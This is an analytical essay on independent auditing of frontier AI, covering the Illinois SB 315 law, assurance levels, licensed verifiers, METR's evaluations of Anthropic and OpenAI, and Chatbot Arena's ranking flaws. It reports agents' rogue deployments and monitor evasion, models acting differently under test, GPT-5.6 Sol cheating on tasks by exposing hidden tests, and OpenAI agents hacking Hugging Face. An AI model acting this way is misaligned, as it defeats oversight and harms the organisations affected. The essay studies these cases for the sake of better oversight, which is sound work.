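Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. The state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of it follows earlier laws in California and New York, but it also requires independent audits, which neither of those laws does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

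The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several kinds of model behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models.

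The yearly audit checks compliance with these framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can therefore check whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the company keeps its promises. A company that promised little could pass easily. However, the Act requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish and justify the change within 30 days, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so critics could at least see a company weakening its promises.

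| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company, within rules on competence and conflicts of interest |
| Who pays? | Not stated, but the company does the hiring | The company retains the auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| What is the standard? | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | The Act's framework requirements, audited under "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
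| What may the auditor see? | Not stated | The Act has rules on access and on protecting company secrets |
| What must the company publish? | Nothing | A high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report |
| What follows a bad finding? | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | The attorney general can seek a fine if the company broke the law |

The accord lacks most of the terms that would make its audits comparable. Desai observes that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise with a month of hostile testing and another with a short review of documents. "Operating as intended" also lets the company decide what is intended, so an alarm that misses clever escapes would meet the standard if the company meant it to catch only the crudest ones.

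The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves. The task force might fill others. In October it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects that include "model control and accountability", and it has 120 days to answer such questions, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

Illinois has settled more of the terms, but its audits will rely on standards that hardly exist for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the Act's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but they govern how an auditor gathers evidence and documents a conclusion, and do not set a limit on how many jailbreaks a safe model may allow.

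The penalties are small too. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the audit report goes to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a large company, these amounts are far below the European Commission's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The embarrassment of a bad summary may matter more than the Illinois fine.

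### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for better audits in January 2026, before either regime existed. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1 the auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2 the auditor covers risks across the company, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. The auditor may need access to the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. At AAL-3 the auditor assumes even less. At AAL-4 the evidence is strong enough to rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusion.

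Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at AAL-1, though most outside assessments still use only public information and public products. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The group thinks no one can yet reach the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that the company's records are complete, that the model under test is the one customers use, and that the company isn't training another model on undisclosed computers. Even an honest company would struggle to prove all this. The group therefore calls for research into, and early trials of, the methods these levels would need.

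### One claim at two levels

A company could make the claim "our safeguards block misuse" testable by stating that its filter stops at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons.

An AAL-1 auditor might send the model 1,000 such requests and find that three get through. The true failure rate for such requests is then very probably below 0.9%, which supports the company's figure. But the auditor has not verified several assumptions, including that customers get the same filter and that the company did not tune it to these requests.

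The figure is also a weaker measure of misuse risk than it seems, because a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 500 attempts has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the chance falls to about 6% per account. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on whether the company actually closes accounts and how easily the same person can open another.

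An AAL-2 auditor could find out by comparing the log of blocked requests with the list of closed accounts, asking the monitoring staff how long they take to respond, and checking whether any customers or employees use the model without the filter. If the records showed that closing an account takes three days on average, the auditor could no longer accept that the safeguards block misuse by a persistent attacker, even though the filter would still stop 99.7% of requests.

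Even this auditor has to assume that the logs are genuine, so a company that kept an unfiltered version off its records could deceive an AAL-2 audit.

The finding would also be valid only briefly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of them no longer applies. Here the conditions might be a particular version of the model, the same filter and the 20-request limit. A new release would void the result until someone tested again. Matters that change more slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, could be reviewed periodically, while software monitored the filter continuously. Illinois's yearly cycle suits governance much better than the filter, which could change the week after the auditor leaves.

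### Independence and payment

The same plan would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. Under the plan, finding alternatives to fees from the audited company is urgent. The results in Gujarat, where plants stopped paying their auditors directly, seem to support that urgency, although the experiment changed several other things at once. METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids the problem by refusing payment from developers, but a market of hired auditors can't work that way.

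Illinois's ban on financial interests would presumably stop an auditor from owning shares in a developer. But it can't stop the auditor from taking a fee from the developer, or from hoping for another the next year, because the developer has to hire an auditor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter goes further for evaluators who work inside a company. Its signatories would exclude any organisation that a frontier company owns or governs. They also want each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This looks like a useful safeguard against lenient auditors, since a company would have to find several of them, and a single favourable report would stand out from the rest.

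### Verifiers with a government licence

Under another approach, the government decides who may audit AI systems. It licenses private expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether a system meets set criteria. The company may still choose among the licensed bodies.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, survey American laws and bills on these organisations. California passed the first full framework in September 2026. Organisations have until 2028 to earn a state designation, for which they must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire them. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five such bodies, and Virginia is studying whether the idea would work. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress,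 would require assessments every six months by bodies that the Commerce Department licenses. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backs the bill and that leading developers have discussed a single standards body like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers.

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but argue in their November 2026 critique that lawmakers are creating them faster than anyone is designing them. Developers still largely control what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. The group sees the recent enthusiasm for evaluators inside AI companies as a step towards capture, because it makes evaluation on the company's terms seem normal. It cites Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice as one example of how quickly companies are settling these arrangements themselves.

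Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of the laws focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, while much everyday harm depends on how somebody uses a model. The same model might need an outside check when it sorts job applications but not when it drafts emails. They would therefore tie each audit finding to a particular version, use and group of users, and would not let a company present it as approval of the model in general. They would have lawmakers, not IVOs, decide which risks deserve regulation.

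This is persuasive for hiring software, where an unfair result depends on the employer's data and on who reviews the decisions. It is less persuasive for a model that can design a weapon or break into networks. Thieves could steal such a model before it had any customers, so an audit that waited for a defined use would come too late. The two kinds of audit also need different people. A specialist in employment discrimination could test hiring software without knowing anything about viruses, so wider coverage need not take staff away from frontier work.

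Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but it does little to stop a competent one from being lenient to get its contract renewed. If a company can choose any licensed auditor, the auditors have a reason to compete on leniency, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008.

### Who audits the auditors

To keep developers from shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer modeled on the American accounting board. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval, and it could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. An auditor would have more to fear from losing its accreditation, and with it every client, than from offending one developer and losing that developer's business.

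The threat only works if the overseer can recognise a bad audit. It would need access to the evidence and staff who can repeat some of the tests, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. Only six frontier developers have signed the accord, so an overseer could repeat part of every audit instead of checking a random sample of audits. It would still need protection from capture, since a government that controlled its appointments could influence all the auditors through that one office.

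The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, defended the audit requirement by pointing to an existing "ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, list adding auditors quickly without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. Both can be right, because an accounting firm may be able to check whether a company followed its approval process but not whether a model can do more than it shows in tests. Lawmakers moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives firms time to hire. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If that continues, the extra time may not be enough.

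Accreditation could at least stop firms from claiming skills they lack. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for specialities, and would let auditors subcontract or form consortia. An accounting firm could then examine a developer's records while a specialist laboratory tested the model. If the initial requirements were too strict, very few firms would qualify, and those firms might already have worked for the developers they would audit. A provisional certificate that limits a new firm to simpler work seems a sensible compromise.

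Several of the people who recommend audits also sell them. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Brundage's co-authors include employees of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certificate for AI agents. Kalkar and Chowdhury, who co-wrote the IVO critique, work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company. These interests are a reason to be wary when they call for more audits, or for qualifications they already hold. There is less reason to be wary of proposals that would cost auditors money, such as waiting periods between jobs and an overseer with power to end their business.

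The remaining objection is that audits will become checklists. An auditor who fears a lawsuit or a lost contract is safest checking items that nobody can dispute, such as whether a policy exists and a manager signed it. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, and want auditors to set their own measures, widen an audit when something looks wrong, and judge a company against the industry's best practice as well as its own promises.

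That freedom makes the overseer's work harder, because it is much harder to show that an auditor's judgement was bad, and not merely different from the overseer's, than to show that the auditor skipped an item on a list. An overseer that punished only clear mistakes would push auditors back towards the checklist. Requiring auditors to explain their reasoning in the report, as the plan does, can limit this problem, because the overseer can then check whether the evidence supports the conclusion even where no rule dictated which evidence to collect.

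## METR: an unpaid outside evaluator that works by the companies' consent

METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. It refuses payment from developers but relies on them for access to unreleased models, internal records and free computing power, which they can stop providing.

### Money from donors, access from developers

METR began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and split off in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI agents. METR lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

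In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That summer it used roughly $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models for an investigation at OpenAI. METR could have paid for the computing itself with less than 1% of the $71 million, but it could not have bought the internal logs it was investigating, because OpenAI doesn't sell them. METR therefore depends on developers mainly for access.

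A leak could end that access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. METR has still had security problems. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

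METR has no authority over developers. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. If it finds a problem, it can tell the company, publish the finding or brief lawmakers, as its president, Chris Painter, did in written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

### The first Frontier Risk Report

Most outside evaluations examine one model shortly before its release. METR wanted to assess whole companies at regular intervals, including the models they use only internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The trial tested whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

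The work had four phases:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
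4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments but did not ask for their approval.

METR also drew on a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the company's monitors, which is hard to do from outside.

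METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

### What the companies could still control

No company could veto the public report. METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval, so this was a real gain in independence. But METR also disclosed several ways the pilot had protected the companies.

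The most serious weakness in the terms was that a company could withdraw at any time until it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. A company could read a damning private report and then leave. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, METR could have described the other four accurately and still given readers too favourable a view of the industry. There is no sign that any company left, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal secret.

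METR also let the companies remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. It flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without notice. METR had set itself a fairly high threshold for contesting redactions.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Careful authors often do this, and it would bias the report only if weak claims that flattered a company were more likely to stay in. Outsiders can't check that without seeing the drafts. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of limited use to a regulator who wants to know which of the four has the weakest safeguards.

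METR said that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions within it, but it stands by its conclusions. These admissions make METR more believable, since it had little to gain from them, but readers can't judge from them how much the relationships changed the report.

### Public disagreement with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence that it will criticise a company it depends on. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR found that the section making this argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

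Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

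METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic could accept this conclusion more easily than a finding that the model was dangerous. METR went a little further in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

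Anthropic planned to correct the February report, so METR reviewed both the original and the expected changes, and advised readers to rely on its review of the original. Without a review of the original, a company could fix a flaw after the reviewer found it and leave no public record of the first version.

Anthropic's rights over these reviews have varied. It could veto or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. It used neither right, and the METR team made only minor changes after hearing from the company. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers who know about it may leave out the statements most likely to provoke it.

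### When the model knows it is being tested

An outside evaluator also has to deal with models that behave differently under test. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, which the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is a kind of evidence no evaluator can have before a release.

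METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, for the Frontier Risk Report, METR put little weight on behavioural benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It looked instead at what agents had done in practice, including incidents that companies reported privately and cheating on METR's tasks. This approach addresses evaluation awareness, since a model has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing real work. But it also makes METR more dependent on what companies choose to tell it, because only the company knows how many incidents there have been.

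### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also ruin a test of capability. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds at half the tasks. METR estimates it from software tasks of many lengths.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way before its release. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score.

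The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a human 30 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on ten and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20%, so the 50% point must be below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the 50% point is above 30 hours, where the evaluator may have few tasks or none. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves four successes in ten, a rate of 40% based on half as much data.

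METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose account the test was meant to check.

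METR found some reassurance in the cheating, because OpenAI had detected misbehaviour inside the company and told METR about it. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour.

A company's success at catching overt misbehaviour is weak evidence that it would catch the concealed kind. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. Honest models and models that hide their misbehaviour well would produce the same clean results, and METR thinks evaluators could tell them apart only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

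METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to protect secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

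### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

The three investigators were to be at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They worked at first from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They noted in their second report that the data were still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 records from a broader search. They also spoke in some depth with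 nine OpenAI researchers. An outside team can evidently get more information from a willing company by pointing out gaps, although OpenAI was free to refuse.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they worked together on the attack, but this was also out of scope and the team could not pursue it.

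OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It allowed them to quote thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and they paraphrased others. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. This went further than in June, when METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone.

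There were far too many records for three people to read, so the team handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The team warned that the model had made mistakes and might have described the agents' conduct too charitably.

The investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, though readers could easily take each report as confirming the other.

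Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledged that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure even when the company it is evaluating cooperates, because other companies are watching how it treats that company.

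### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time for its next exercise, a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

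Two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). However, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models during the exercise, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

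METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Unlike in the spring pilot, METR had an explicit right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

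METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear, because the public has to rely on METR's reading when another expert might reasonably reach a different one. Anthropic could protect its secrets and still allow a second opinion by showing the same data to another evaluator.

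The exercise did show that an outsider with access to private documents can catch problems that readers of the public version cannot. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

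### Why METR may need the companies more than they need it

A developer that stops working with METR can turn to other evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. METR has far fewer alternatives, because only a few companies build frontier models. Its first risk report covered four companies, so if one had refused to take part again, METR would have lost a quarter of its subjects. Without a developer's help, METR can test a public model, as it has done with DeepSeek's, but it can't examine how the company monitors its internal agents.

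Breaking with METR would do the developer some harm. Anthropic has publicly promised outside assessment, so ending METR's access after a harsh report would look suspicious. But the risk of suspicion deters a company only if people would find out, and the silent exit in the spring pilot removed this pressure. By the autumn, METR had the right to disclose redactions, which restores a little of it.

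*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges is right that the comparison fails, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges's conclusion goes too far, because METR has found errors in Anthropic's published arguments and made them public. This is a check on the company's claims, even if it isn't one on its conduct.

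METR also can't make a company keep a promise of access. Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the November agreements and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the agreements fall short of that pledge.

### What METR now proposes

METR's later proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, describes three kinds of analysis that developers could carry out with METR. The first examines a company's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. The second assesses whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. The third measures how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. All three still need the company's consent.

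Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks it is too early to speak of "auditing" such risks. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra complains of unverifiable safety claims, as Brundage and colleagues do, and adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be open, because researchers can't develop standards from the private judgements of a few evaluators.

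To find out whether training has taught a model to hide its misbehaviour, an evaluator has to know how the company trained it. Developers have good commercial reasons to resist sharing this information, because it is among the things competitors would most like to learn. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack.

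## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public votes

Chatbot Arena is a free website where members of the public compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Voters see only the answers and need no contract with a developer. According to *Arena (AI platform)*, the site opened on 24 April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later changed its name to LMArena, then to Arena. It now belongs to a company valued at $3.1 billion, which sells services to some of the developers whose models it ranks.

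### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a request, and the site shows two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before choosing the better answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so a model can't win on its maker's reputation.

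Simply counting wins would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo system in chess, to give each model a rating R. The chance that model i beats model j is

*1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))*

Suppose model i has a rating of 1,450 and model j has 1,350. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The chance that i wins is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

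The site's software calculates the ratings by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. This also lets it compare models that were never paired with each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points ahead of C and should beat it 76% of the time.

That inference can fail if the questions change after a model leaves the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian requests rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left before then kept a rating based mostly on other languages. In the paper's simulation of four models, withdrawing one halfway through a change of tasks produced a completely different final ranking.

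### What a crowd can judge

Once a test's fixed questions are on the internet, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Arena's visitors bring new questions every day. The visitors are numerous and mostly strangers to one another, so one biased judge has little effect, and no committee decides what a good answer looks like. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied the first 240,000 votes and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters, though they ran the site and so had an interest in that result.

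Many of the questions are repeats. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 conversations held between November 2024 and April 2025, they lost about 20% of the requests. The questions also reflect users' particular interests. A sample of 33,000 requests contained dozens about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

A more basic limitation is that voters often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. This objection seems too harsh for a request such as "build me a web page", where the voter can see whether the page works, but it is fair for medical or legal advice.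 The ratings are also relative, so the top model may still be unsafe.

Chatbot Arena has no central judge, but its operators decide which models appear, how often they appear, and which results the public sees.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues assembled data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of those models. This gives them a stake in the dispute, although they drew much of their data from public records.

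"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once under code names, learn the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. From January to March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions this way and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories, and inferred that only some developers knew they could test several versions.

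Developers also gain data from the site, because every comparison can give them a real user's request. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models contained only 47.

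### Llama 4

Meta ran its private tests just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of the models, Maverick, went straight to second place. This confused users, who found it worse than some lower-ranked models, possibly because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. People who chose Maverick for its ranking therefore got a model the voters had not judged.

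Meta could have gained from choosing among its variants and from tuning a model to suit the voters. The published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Both are forms of Goodharting, but they call for different remedies.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,300. Each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes between well-matched models would produce. About two-thirds of the scores will fall between 1,290 and 1,310, but the highest will be about two standard deviations above the average, at 1,320. If the developer publishes only that score, the public will see a rating about 20 points too high, even though no one has tampered with a vote.

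The excess grows slowly with the number of variants. It averages about 6 points for two variants, 15 for ten and 22 for fifty.

A model rated 20 points above another has about a 53% chance of beating it, a difference users would hardly notice. But because many models have similar ratings, 20 points can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

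New votes reduce the excess. If the chosen variant collects as many votes after release as it had before, its combined rating will be 10 points too high. With nine times as many, it will be 2 points too high. A rating based only on votes after release would have no excess on average. But a developer gets most of its publicity on launch day, when the rating is least reliable.

### The operators' reply

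Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was statistical noise. Arena was right, but a developer that can discard the lower of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

The operators also objected to a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The size of that gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The operators estimate that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect then fades. The simple method above gives about 14 points for the same case, so the operators' figure is plausible and 100 points looks much too high as an estimate of error. When variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real because the developer has found a better model.

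The argument over data shares was partly about definitions. The operators put open models' share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. But the study reports 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to the operators' figure.

In response to the charge of favouritism, the operators said that their policy, public since March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. They promised that a future version of the policy would state that everyone could test multiple variants. That promise suggests the old version had not made this clear, and if only some developers knew they could do this, they still had an unfair advantage.

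### The rules since then

By late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* met some of the researchers' demands.

| What Singh and colleagues wanted | Arena's rules in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a model |
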